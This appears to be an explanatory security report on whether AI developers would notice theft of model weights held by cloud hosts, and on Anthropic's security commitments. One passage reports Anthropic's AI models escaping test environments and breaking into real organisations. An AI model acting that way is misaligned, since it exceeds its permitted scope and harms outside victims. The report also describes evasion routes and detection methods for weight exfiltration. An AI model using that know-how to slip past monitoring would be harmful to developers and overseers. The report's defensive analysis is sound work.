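Some providers first suspected a problem on the customer's side, which explains much of the delay after customers saw the first sign of compromise, but not why customers saw it first. Microsoft first looked for malware on its customers' devices, and Okta first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. CircleCI and Codecov moved much faster. Oracle does not fit this explanation, because it may have known about the intrusion before denying it.

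When a customer reports a compromise, it is usually sensible for the provider to suspect that the breach is on the customer's side, and for Snowflake in 2024 this was correct. However, a rough calculation for BeyondTrust's report suggests that surprisingly little evidence should be enough to change a provider's mind.

Suppose Okta had assumed that only one in 100 reports of a stolen account was due to a breach at Okta, which is odds of 99 to 1 against. If its support system was leaking, the chance of an attack within 30 minutes of an upload would be, say, one in two. If malware on the administrator's laptop was to blame, the attack could have come in any of the roughly 4,300 half-hours in three months, so the chance of it falling in that one was about 1 in 4,300. The timing is therefore over 2,000 times more likely if Okta was leaking, which changes the odds from 99 to 1 against a breach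 at Okta to about 22 to 1 in favour.

That estimate is too confident, because some malware might wait for a new browser recording and use it immediately. But even if one malware theft in 100 happened that soon after an upload, the probability of a leak at Okta would still be about one in three, which is easily enough to justify searching every log. The figure also excludes 1Password's report three days earlier, which should have raised the estimate further.

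The numbers are made up, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. A provider can reasonably doubt the customer at first, as long as it searches its own systems at the same time. The search takes some staff time, whereas a wrong guess leaves an intruder among all its customers.

### How organisations usually learn of a breach

There are no published figures on how often customers detect a provider's compromise before the provider does. In Mandiant's figures, the closest available, the share of victims that found the first evidence themselves rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025, while the share that learned from an outside party fell from 43% to 34%.

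Ransomware affects these averages because its operators announce themselves to get paid. In ransomware cases, the attacker gave the first notice 44% of the time and an outside party only 15%. The outside share was 34% overall, so it must have been higher in cases without ransomware. Those are more relevant here because none of the intruders in the seven cases locked their victims' files.

Outside warnings also tend to come later. According to longform.social, a secondary source for the Mandiant report, the median intrusion had lasted 25 days when the victim learned of it from outside and nine days when the victim found the evidence itself. Part of the difference may be that outsiders have more time to notice intruders the victim misses.

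The 52% figure measures only how often organisations "first detected evidence of malicious activity internally" (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). They may still have been wrong about where the activity came from. 1Password would count as having detected its intruder internally, although for three weeks it attributed the intrusion to malware on a laptop.

A single campaign can also fall into more than one category. In the 2023 Microsoft breach, the State Department found the evidence itself and told Microsoft, which told the Commerce Department. If Mandiant had investigated all three, it would have recorded one internal detection and two outside warnings, which would not show that the customer knew first in State's case and the provider knew first in Commerce's.

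Mandiant also sees only the organisations that hire it. It therefore misses companies that never notice an intruder, and may also miss those that catch one within an hour and don't need outside help. Kutscher describes thefts in which attackers break into a software supplier and use its stored keys and tokens to enter customers' systems. This is the same kind of attack as those on CircleCI and Anodot, but he gives no figures for who noticed the thefts first.

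### The cases nobody hears about

The four customer-first cases are a poor guide to how often customers alert a provider to its own breach, because such a discovery is newsworthy and the customer often has a reason to publicize it, such as a security product to advertise. A provider that catches an intruder before he reaches any customer may not have to tell anyone. Most such cases, which would make providers look better, are probably missing from the public record.

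Some customer-first cases must be missing too. A customer might report a strange login, hear that the cause is probably phishing, change a password and forget about it. 1Password had already ruled out the Okta support engineer as the cause, and if BeyondTrust had not kept pressing, 1Password might never have learned the real one. Nobody knows which kind of missing case is more common, so the table can't show whether customers usually or rarely detect breaches first.

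Comparisons within one breach are more reliable. Okta eventually worked out which customers' files the intruders had opened, including customers that had noticed nothing, so the figure of 130 in 134 does not depend on who chose to publish. It is still slightly too favourable to customers, because the breach might never have come to light if none of them had noticed.

When a breach is discovered from the intruder's side, whether it becomes public does not depend on the victim noticing it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its AI models had left their test environments and broken into real organisations. It found them by reviewing its own tests after a similar incident at OpenAI. According to The Record, Anthropic said the affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves. These were not breaches of cloud providers, and three incidents are far too few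 to estimate how often victims notice.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems. It was testing Anthropic under a scheme that invites outsiders to look for flaws, and it intended to report the intrusion. Its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, through other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral earlier that year.

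The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

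凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's reply. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The systems Cathedral reached held some business contact details for customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic switched off the affected products until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

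*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that the company cut off access the same day. If so, Anthropic, a customer of the software companies, saw the first sign. Cathedral says it notified those companies of the flaws, but it has not publicly tied the flaws to any named product. None of the companies has said publicly that it had noticed anything.

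The Anthropic incident is less clearly a compromise of a provider. A flaw in a supplier's product might have let Cathedral into the supplier's own systems, or only into Anthropic's account. If it was only Anthropic's account, the incident would resemble the Snowflake thefts more than the Okta breach, although the weakness was a software flaw and not a stolen password.

Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the government, so it benefits from an alarming result, while Anthropic benefits from a reassuring one. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought the problems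 were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but acknowledged that connected software is a difficult problem for every company.

Anthropic's complaint about undisclosed activity suggests that its records contained actions missing from Cathedral's report, which would support its claim that it was watching. But its statement covers only "some" of the activity, and Anthropic has not said how long Cathedral had been inside before the first alert. A thief would not have sent a report, so Anthropic would have had to work out the rest from what its monitoring had caught.

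## Which of these warnings an AI developer would get about its weights

Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached its model weights. Its models run on several cloud companies' machines, so whether Anthropic would notice a theft of the weights depends partly on which copy the thief took. If he copied them from a tenant that Anthropic runs itself, Anthropic might get the kind of warning the State Department got. If he took them from a service the cloud provider runs, or from the systems beneath Anthropic's tenant, Anthropic would probably learn of the theft only if the provider noticed it or the thief tried to sell the weights.

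### Who hosts whose weights

Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others (Morningstar, *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*). Before it listed its shares in November 2026, it disclosed commitments to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). A filing on 10 November gave the Microsoft figure as $49.2 billion (Eastmoney, *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元*, 2026). The analyst Nick Patience counts SpaceX among Anthropic's three largest commitments, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, mentions a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion.

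These are promises to spend money, partly on data centres not yet built, so they don't show where Anthropic's weights are. But a computer needs a model's weights to run it, so there must be a copy wherever Claude runs.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure as a Microsoft service. Amazon sells access to GPT-6 and other OpenAI models through its Bedrock service, according to Pydantic's *AWS Bedrock*. In 2025, OpenAI signed contracts to rent computing capacity from Oracle and CoreWeave.

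Google develops its Gemini models and runs them in its own data centres, so if someone broke into its cloud and copied Gemini, no separate customer could notice. Google's security staff, unlike Anthropic's, can inspect every layer of the system, and Microsoft found Midnight Blizzard in its own mailboxes much as a customer might have. But Microsoft, Okta, CircleCI and Codecov could also see their own systems, and each first learned of a break-in from a customer between 2021 and 2023.

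### Who runs the model

A developer using another company's cloud can either rent machines and run the model on them in its own tenant, or use a managed model service. In a managed model service, the developer gives the model to the cloud provider, which runs it and sells access to it.

The same model is often available both ways on the same cloud:

| How customers reach the model | Who runs it |
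|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Claude or OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft |

The services' names do not make clear whether Anthropic or the cloud provider operates them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates the service of that name on AWS's infrastructure, while AWS handles logins and billing. For customers who set up their workspace before 18 September 2026, Anthropic may run the model outside AWS. AWS operates everything in Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes a similar pair of options at Google. Microsoft says its Claude offering runs on Azure machines but Anthropic operates it.

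A developer that operates the service presumably has its own tenant and logs, and can watch its weights there. With a managed service, it is unclear whether the developer can see anything.

### What a developer can see in Bedrock

The clearest answer comes from AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, which says that AWS keeps a dedicated deployment account for each developer (or "model provider") whose models it sells, and that the developer has no access to it. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, from December 2025, adds that models run only in an account that Bedrock owns. Anthropic's customer guide, *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, still said in November 2026 that Anthropic's staff "have no access to the inference infrastructure", the machines that run the model.

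A 2024 answer in the AWS forum thread *is there any documentation on how aws bedrock can be hipaa eligible* quotes earlier documentation in which developers already uploaded their models to an "escrow account" and could not see Bedrock's logs.

As AWS says, the arrangement protects Bedrock's customers. A hospital that sends patients' notes to Claude through Bedrock does not have to trust Anthropic with them. But it also stops Anthropic from checking who has been reading its weights.

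Bedrock's logs go to the customer who uses the model. A customer can choose to record its questions and the model's answers, and AWS says that neither it nor the developer can see those records. AWS also keeps some traffic to look for abuse. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days (with a temporary exemption for some customers) but does not share it with the developer. Even if the developer could see these records, they would not help much, because a log of questions and answers does not record someone copying the file that holds the weights.

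AWS says it logs and audits any access to systems that store or process customers' data. Its public documents do not offer developers the records that concern their weights, although a customer as large as Anthropic could have negotiated access to them privately.

The design of Mantle, the newer of Bedrock's two systems for running models, should make theft harder. AWS says its staff cannot sign in to the machines and that Mantle accepts only software updates with a valid signature. The parts that handle weights also produce hardware proofs of what software they are running, which could give developers another source of evidence if AWS shared them.

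It is unclear how much of this applies to Anthropic's newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are available in Bedrock only through its other entry point, bedrock-runtime. AWS says Bedrock in general uses a "zero operator access" design, but its detailed description is of Mantle.

Google and Microsoft publish less. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* says that Google operates the service and governs how it handles data, but doesn't say who owns the accounts that hold the weights or whether Anthropic can see their logs. Google probably owns the accounts, since it sells Claude as a finished service. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, and OpenAI is probably in the same position there as Anthropic is on Google Cloud, though a private agreement with Microsoft may give it more access.

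A developer whose model runs in a managed service is in much the same position as the customers who uploaded browser recordings to Okta's support system. Both have given a valuable file to their provider, and only the provider can see who opens it.

### The five warnings

The earlier cases produced five kinds of warning that could in principle apply to weights. The developer itself would see two of them, access by an unusual reader and a session without a login, only if the thief worked inside the developer's own cloud tenant.

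| Warning | Earlier case | Thief copies weights from the developer's tenant | Thief copies them from a managed service or beneath the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual reader in a log | State Department | Yes, if the developer logs reads | Only the provider could see it |
| A session without a login | BeyondTrust | Yes, if he uses an employee's stolen session | Only the provider could see it |
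| A checksum that does not match | Codecov | No | No |
| Later use of a stolen secret | CircleCI | Only if he takes and uses other secrets too | Only if he takes and uses other secrets too |
| Data for sale | Snowflake, Oracle | Only if he wants money or attention | Only if he wants money or attention |

#### An unusual reader

The State Department listed the programs that normally opened its mail and investigated when a different one appeared. A developer could do the same for the programs that read its weights, such as those that load the model onto servers, test it, train it further and back it up.

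The developer would first have to turn on logging of reads, which AWS and Google Cloud leave off by default. The logs should probably be manageable to store and search, because weights are a small number of very large files. Even a model split into 100 files and loaded 2,000 times a week would add only 200,000 log entries a week.

Researchers make the list harder to maintain, because they keep starting new experiments that need the weights. Some copies may also be outside the cloud. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although he expects this to become less common. If someone copied the weights from a laptop, the cloud storage log would show only the researcher's original download.

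#### A session without a login

BeyondTrust noticed that an administrator's account was active from Malaysia without a login from there. The same check would work against a thief who steals an engineer's session token, as CircleCI's intruder did, and uses it to reach the weights.

It would not work on most ordinary reads of the weights, because servers make those reads through service accounts, which do not log in the way people do. The developer would need to compare each of these reads with another record that should match it, such as a list of the servers the developer has started.

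The warning may also come before the thief gets to the weights. In November 2023, intruders spent days searching Cloudflare's wiki and bug reports, and Cloudflare caught them when they added an account to a group of administrators. A thief who has to give himself access to the weights will probably also leave an entry in the default logs.

#### A checksum that does not match

A checksum can reveal that someone has altered the weights, but not that someone has copied them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names manipulated answers as the other main danger of a compromised server, and an attacker could manipulate answers by replacing the weights with an altered version. The developer could detect this by comparing the file's checksum with one stored elsewhere. In a managed service, the developer would have to ask the provider to make the comparison and trust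 the result.

#### Later use of a stolen secret

The main difference between weights and what intruders stole in the earlier cases is that a thief can use weights without returning to a system that somebody is watching. Storm-0558's signing key was useless until the group presented a forged token to Microsoft's mail service. The Okta tokens worked only in the tenants of Okta's customers, and the stolen Amazon keys worked only at Amazon. Almost every customer that detected its provider's compromise did so when the thieves used what they had stolen.

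Someone who has copied a model's weights does not have to return to the developer's systems. He can run the model on his own specialised chips if he has enough of them, and the developer has no log of what happens there. Oracle's customers were in a similar position after the theft of its staff directory, and none of them is known to have noticed anything before the stolen data was listed for sale.

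The developer also can't undo the theft. Okta cancelled the stolen tokens once it knew about them, and Microsoft blocked the stolen key. The State Department's warning came after the intruders had been reading mail for days, but it still stopped them from reading more. If a warning came after someone had copied the weights, the developer could investigate, inform the government and protect its next model, but the thief would still have the copied weights.

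Decoys can partly make up for this. A decoy Amazon key alerted a CircleCI customer when the thief tried to use it. A developer could keep similar keys next to its weights, in case a thief takes everything he finds and tries the keys. It could also create a decoy model file that no program has reason to open. That file would trigger an alert when someone read it, even if he never used it. If the read happened inside a managed service or in the infrastructure beneath the tenant, however, only the provider would see it.

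If the thief sold public access to the model, the developer might recognise its answers. The resemblance wouldn't prove the weights were stolen, because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers until it responds similarly.

#### Data for sale

A developer could check a sample of stolen weights more conclusively than Oracle's customers could check their staff records. Nobody could guess a few thousand of a model's weights, so a sample that matched the developer's own copy would be real.

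The match would not show where the thief got the weights, because the developer may have placed identical copies with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. Each host could reasonably suspect another host or the developer's own staff. Okta and Microsoft each lost days by looking for the problem at the customer first, and with several hosts a dispute over the source could last much longer. In principle, a developer could give each host a slightly different copy so that a leaked one would identify its source, but a thief might alter the weights before selling them.

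### One extra copy among 2,000

This example uses invented numbers to show what different alarms would catch. A developer keeps a 1-terabyte model in its own tenant, and 2,000 servers each load it once a week, for a total of 2,000 terabytes of normal reads a week. A thief who copies the model once adds 1 terabyte, or 0.05%, to that week's total.

An alarm based on traffic volume would miss the thief, who needs to copy the model only once. If around 1% of the servers restart each week and reload the model, normal traffic varies by up to 20 terabytes or so, and the developer has to set the alarm above that level to avoid constant false alarms. The thief would have to copy the model about 20 times to set it off.

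A list of permitted readers would do much better. If the developer has recorded which accounts its servers use, it can raise an alert whenever any other account reads the weights. A single read is enough to trigger the alert, even though the thief adds only 0.05% to the traffic.

The list fails if the thief has taken over one of the permitted accounts. The developer could still detect the theft by matching every load to a server that it had started or restarted. In a week with 20 restarts, there should be 2,020 loads, so a 2,021st would have no explanation. This is BeyondTrust's check applied to machines, and it requires the developer to have complete records of its own servers. Missing records and servers that crash while loading would also cause mismatches, so the developer would have some false alarms to investigate.

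Now suppose the thief has broken into the provider's own storage systems, beneath the tenant, and copies the model there. The developer's log shows 2,020 loads, the number the developer expected. All come from permitted accounts, and each matches a server.

The three checks fail through no fault of the developer. The log records requests to the storage service, and the thief has not made one. He also wouldn't make one if he copied the model from a running server's memory through the software that controls the physical machine. Turning on more of the developer's own logs would make no difference. A provider-access log might record the copying if the thief used a route it covers.

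### Counting what leaves

Data leaving a developer's servers is easier to monitor than data arriving at them. The 2,000 servers in the example read enormous files but mostly send out text, which takes up very little space. If each server sends 500 megabytes of answers a day, a 1-terabyte copy of the weights leaving through one server would equal 2,000 days of that server's normal output, or one day of normal output from all 2,000 combined.

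A developer can also limit how fast data leaves, which gives it more time to react. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the minimum time for a complete copy to leave is easy to calculate:

| Total limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |

In November 2023, Cloudflare disabled its intruders' account within about 37 minutes of the action that triggered its alert. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could have taken just over a quarter of the model in that time. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 after about two days, in which a thief could have taken about a fifth of the model at 10 megabits per second. A model with most of its numbers missing would probably not work, so a low enough limit on transfer speed would have made even the State Department's detection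 fast enough.

The strictest limit in the table isn't realistic for all of a busy service's traffic, because the 2,000 servers in the example need an average of about 93 megabits per second just to send their answers. But a developer could apply a strict limit to the machines that store the weights, which don't answer users, and a looser one to the servers that do.

A thief might try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* argues that any scheme for detecting this forces the thief to either go slowly or get caught. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a method that compares answers with those of a trusted server and combines weak evidence from many answers. In Bedrock, AWS would have to run such checks, because the developer does not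 see the answers.

Like the logs, these limits cover only the connections that the developer controls. A copy of the weights taken from the infrastructure beneath the developer's tenancy would leave through the provider's network.

### Which thieves would give a warning

The chance of a warning also depends on who wants the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research institute RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. This description comes from a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

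The study defines five security levels, each for a more capable attacker than the last. The FAR.AI talk describes three of them in plain terms:

- **Level 1** can stop amateurs at most.
- **Level 3** is for more advanced threats, such as organised cybercriminals or a malicious insider.
- **Level 5** is for a developer that a nation state has made a priority target.

Levels 2 and 4 fall between these. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal that turns the highest level into requirements for data centres, defines level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking organisations. It assumes these organisations' expertise may be years ahead of anything publicly known.

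The Snowflake thieves rank fairly low on this scale, since a second login factor would have stopped them. Storm-0558, which found a way to use a consumer key to get into government mailboxes, was considerably more capable.

A developer should expect fewer warnings when the thief is more capable. Criminals who want to be paid often announce a theft, but a foreign intelligence service that wants a model for its own government has no reason to. An intelligence service is also the kind of attacker most likely to be able to break into a cloud provider's underlying systems, where the developer has no logs.

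The State Department did catch Storm-0558, a capable espionage group, but the group had to keep returning to the department's mailboxes to read new email. Weights are more like Oracle's staff directory, which the intruder could copy once from the provider's server.

A developer's security level also depends on its hosts. If it protects its own tenant well enough for level 4 but gives a copy of the weights to a provider that can resist only level 3 attackers, a more capable attacker can target that copy. Each additional host gives attackers another target. The developer may not be able to judge how well a managed service protects its weights, because it cannot enter the accounts that hold them.

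### Reasons for optimism

Weights are easier to guard than most of what companies keep in a cloud, because a terabyte of data is hard to move unnoticed, few programs need to read it, and a developer knows which file matters most. The State Department's rule detected the intrusion even though the department had to watch every mailbox in a large organisation.

RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), supports this. It applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of them can leak in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights, by contrast, "can be centralized and secured", as RAND puts it. Developers have not fully done this, since they place copies with several hosts and some have kept weights on laptops.

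AI developers also employ people who can write the necessary rules. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of Cathedral's activity in systems run by outside companies before Cathedral reported it. But skilled staff can still be slow to notice intruders. Cloudflare's took nine days in November 2023.

The largest developers have bargaining power that 1Password and BeyondTrust lacked when they were trying to get answers from Okta. A customer that has promised a provider more than $100 billion should be able to ask for logs that ordinary customers do not get. It might also ask for a named contact in the provider's security team, so that a report about its weights does not spend days with the support desk.

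This power has limits. Sean reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the money whether or not it uses the capacity, so it can't easily threaten to leave after signing. It is also short of computers. Patience cites a survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. He argues that spreading its business across suppliers protects Anthropic, but the big cloud companies still have considerable influence because they own most of the machines.

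Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, lets either side cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic also gained the right to cancel a $34.9 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda after Lambda failed to complete a data centre on time, though Eastmoney reports that Anthropic has no plans to cancel. A developer could presumably negotiate a similar right to cancel if its provider conceals a break-in.

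The most useful record a developer could request would be the provider's own log of every read of the developer's weights by a person or program, including the provider's automated systems. For a managed service, this log would give the developer its first chance to notice an unusual reader. It need not expose customers' questions or answers, so the privacy argument for keeping developers out of Bedrock would not apply. An intruder who controlled enough of the provider's systems might still avoid or alter the log, but would have to do that as well as copy the weights.

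## Whether AI developers' security promises cover their cloud hosts

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its security policy. Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights against corporate spies, and Habryka thought spies at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take the weights from machines their own companies ran. Anthropic's staff replied that this threat was outside the policy.

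Three of the main sets of rules on reporting stolen weights require the developer to tell a regulator about a theft but do not require the host to tell the developer. A developer that wants its host to act on a warning has to get that into the contract.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The version in force in November 2025 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. At the third, ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees.

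It also excluded state-backed groups that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with the resources of a state. A footnote excluded "sophisticated insiders" too, defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access.

Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders on 14 May 2025, about a week before it announced its first use of ASL-3. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model.

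The 2025 policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", where the safeguards might differ. The requirement therefore covered copies of the weights on machines run by other companies. But the list of attackers was unchanged, so it remained unclear whether that list included the host's own staff.

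### Habryka's argument

Habryka set out his case in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). It has four premises:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and none of its exclusions covers teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to those companies. Habryka inferred this from the number of regions in which Amazon and Google sell Claude, and from the announcement that Microsoft would sell it too.
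3. If a senior executive at a host ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs slightly, or divert a new Claude server to a machine of its choosing. Anthropic probably has no cameras there, and no tamper-proof record of who enters.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty, for example by copying a running machine's memory.

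If all four premises are true, Anthropic was not protected against an attacker it had named. Habryka based the fourth partly on a paper by Anthropic about how to protect models on other companies' machines. Most of the measures it described were not standard practice in data centres, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet have them all.

Habryka did not think a theft by a host was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He wrote that an exposed theft would be a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's faked emissions tests, which made it improbable but not unprecedented. He also did not consider Anthropic's choice of hosts especially reckless, but he objected that the company had promised something it was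 not doing.

The low estimate does not invalidate the argument, because Anthropic had defined its attackers by type, not by how likely each was to attack. It does mean that a dishonest host is probably less dangerous in practice than an outsider who breaks into an honest one, as happened to Microsoft and Okta.

In a postscript, Habryka suggested that the new arrangement with Microsoft had made matters worse. He understood that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Google's or Amazon's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's resources could now reach the weights. He said he was not at all confident of this, and gave no direct evidence about the machines that would run Claude.

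### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first. He wrote that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every place it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. He agreed that, if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 change on sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. The two answers are compatible, since Anthropic could apply the same protections and exclude the same attackers from its promise everywhere. But in the second answer, Clinton did not confirm that a host would fail if it tried to extract the weights.

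Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said more directly that the threat was out of scope because of the May change. He doubted that the three companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. With current models, his concern was individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that risk.

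Karnofsky first treated staff at a host as possible insiders, citing a page on insider threats by the US agency CISA. Habryka objected that this would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky explained that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. He did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access, and he was not sure why the policy referred to access to "systems" instead.

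Later in the exchange he added that he counted a partner's employees as in scope if they could physically reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he had not followed every detail of how it had vetted its partners. This narrowed the dispute, because it meant Anthropic did claim to stop some of the people Habryka had in mind.

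### Wording and facts

The two sides' positions on who counted can be set out as follows.

| Who takes the weights from a host | Did the 2025 promise cover it? |
|---|---|
| A criminal gang that breaks into the host | Yes |
| A spy from an unrelated company | Yes |
| A host's employee with no authorised access to the weights | Yes, according to both Habryka and Karnofsky |
| A host's employee with authorised access to the weights | Habryka says yes, Karnofsky says no |
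| A team sent by one of the host's executives | Habryka says yes, Anthropic says no |
| A state-backed group that targets Anthropic | No |

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote about sophisticated insiders is attached to "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the May change by the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. A reader would naturally take both to mean Anthropic's own staff. The footnote gives Karnofsky's reading some support, because it defines these insiders by their access without naming their employer. Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would side with him.

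The participants disagreed on a factual question, whether someone with physical access to a machine can extract the weights from it. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult without authorised access, but said he was not confident. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System. The security firm NCC Group reviewed its design and found no gap that would undermine Amazon's claim that its staff cannot access customers' data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

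Both points may be right. Nitro is good evidence that an ordinary Amazon employee could not read the weights remotely, but weaker evidence that they are safe from a team that can open the machine with help from the people who control its design. Nobody in the exchange cited a test on the machines that run Claude, so outsiders have little basis for deciding.

The last row of the table matters more for the cases in this report than the disputed rows do. Storm-0558, which read the State Department's email, was a state-backed group that chose its targets. If a similar group broke into a cloud provider specifically to get Claude's weights, Anthropic's promise would not cover the theft under either side's reading.

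### The 2026 policy

Habryka proposed three ways to fix the policy. In order of preference, Anthropic could state an exception for its major hosts, replace the word "insider", or define it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision, but added that the policy probably contained too much specific detail.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version has no clause on third-party environments and does not mention cloud hosts as a security risk. In the nearest provision, a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

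One of Anthropic's recommendations is that developers of AI that can do the work of top research teams should be secure against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime for the industry. Companies bound by such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models as well as hosting them, so if they joined such a regime, Anthropic could leave them off its list of likely attackers.

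Anthropic now addresses insiders in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In the February 2026 report, it again wrote that ASL-3 protects against corporate espionage but does not cover insiders with access to systems that process model weights. It did not say whether a cloud host's staff count as insiders. The report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services among those where customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, which required ASL-3.

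According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects attackers to have more openings as it adds computers from providers of "uneven security maturity". The company reportedly also expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes off other ways of copying its models. The summary also reports Anthropic's view that no leading developer can yet stop the most capable state attackers.

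### Preventing a theft and noticing one

Anthropic's commitments concern how hard the weights are to steal, and detection is one of the methods. In 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans that included fake model weights as decoys. The 2025 policy called for monitoring and for "laying traps for potential attackers". Two of the ten controls listed in the February 2026 report, limits on how fast data can leave and central monitoring for unusual activity, are mainly useful for catching a theft in progress.

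When Anthropic introduced the limits, it wrote that it expected eventually to set them so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed. It gave no date for this, and it does not commit in any of these documents to noticing a theft within a set time.

Several of the other controls would have helped against intruders in the earlier cases. Anthropic rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, which would probably have stopped the intruder who used BeyondTrust's session from Malaysia. It also requires a second employee's approval for access to the weights and a new login every hour for powerful cloud accounts.

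These controls apply to people who use Anthropic's own accounts and devices. A thief with access to the cloud provider's systems beneath Anthropic's tenant would not need an Anthropic account, and so would not need a second employee's approval. The February report lists physical attacks and compromise of cloud infrastructure among the six kinds of attack Anthropic considered, but the ten published controls reveal little about how Anthropic would detect either at a host.

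OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Preparedness Framework, at least in the April 2025 version. Its security controls include protection of data centres and continuous monitoring of security logs by staff on call around the clock. OpenAI describes these methods but does not promise that it would notice a theft at Microsoft or Oracle.

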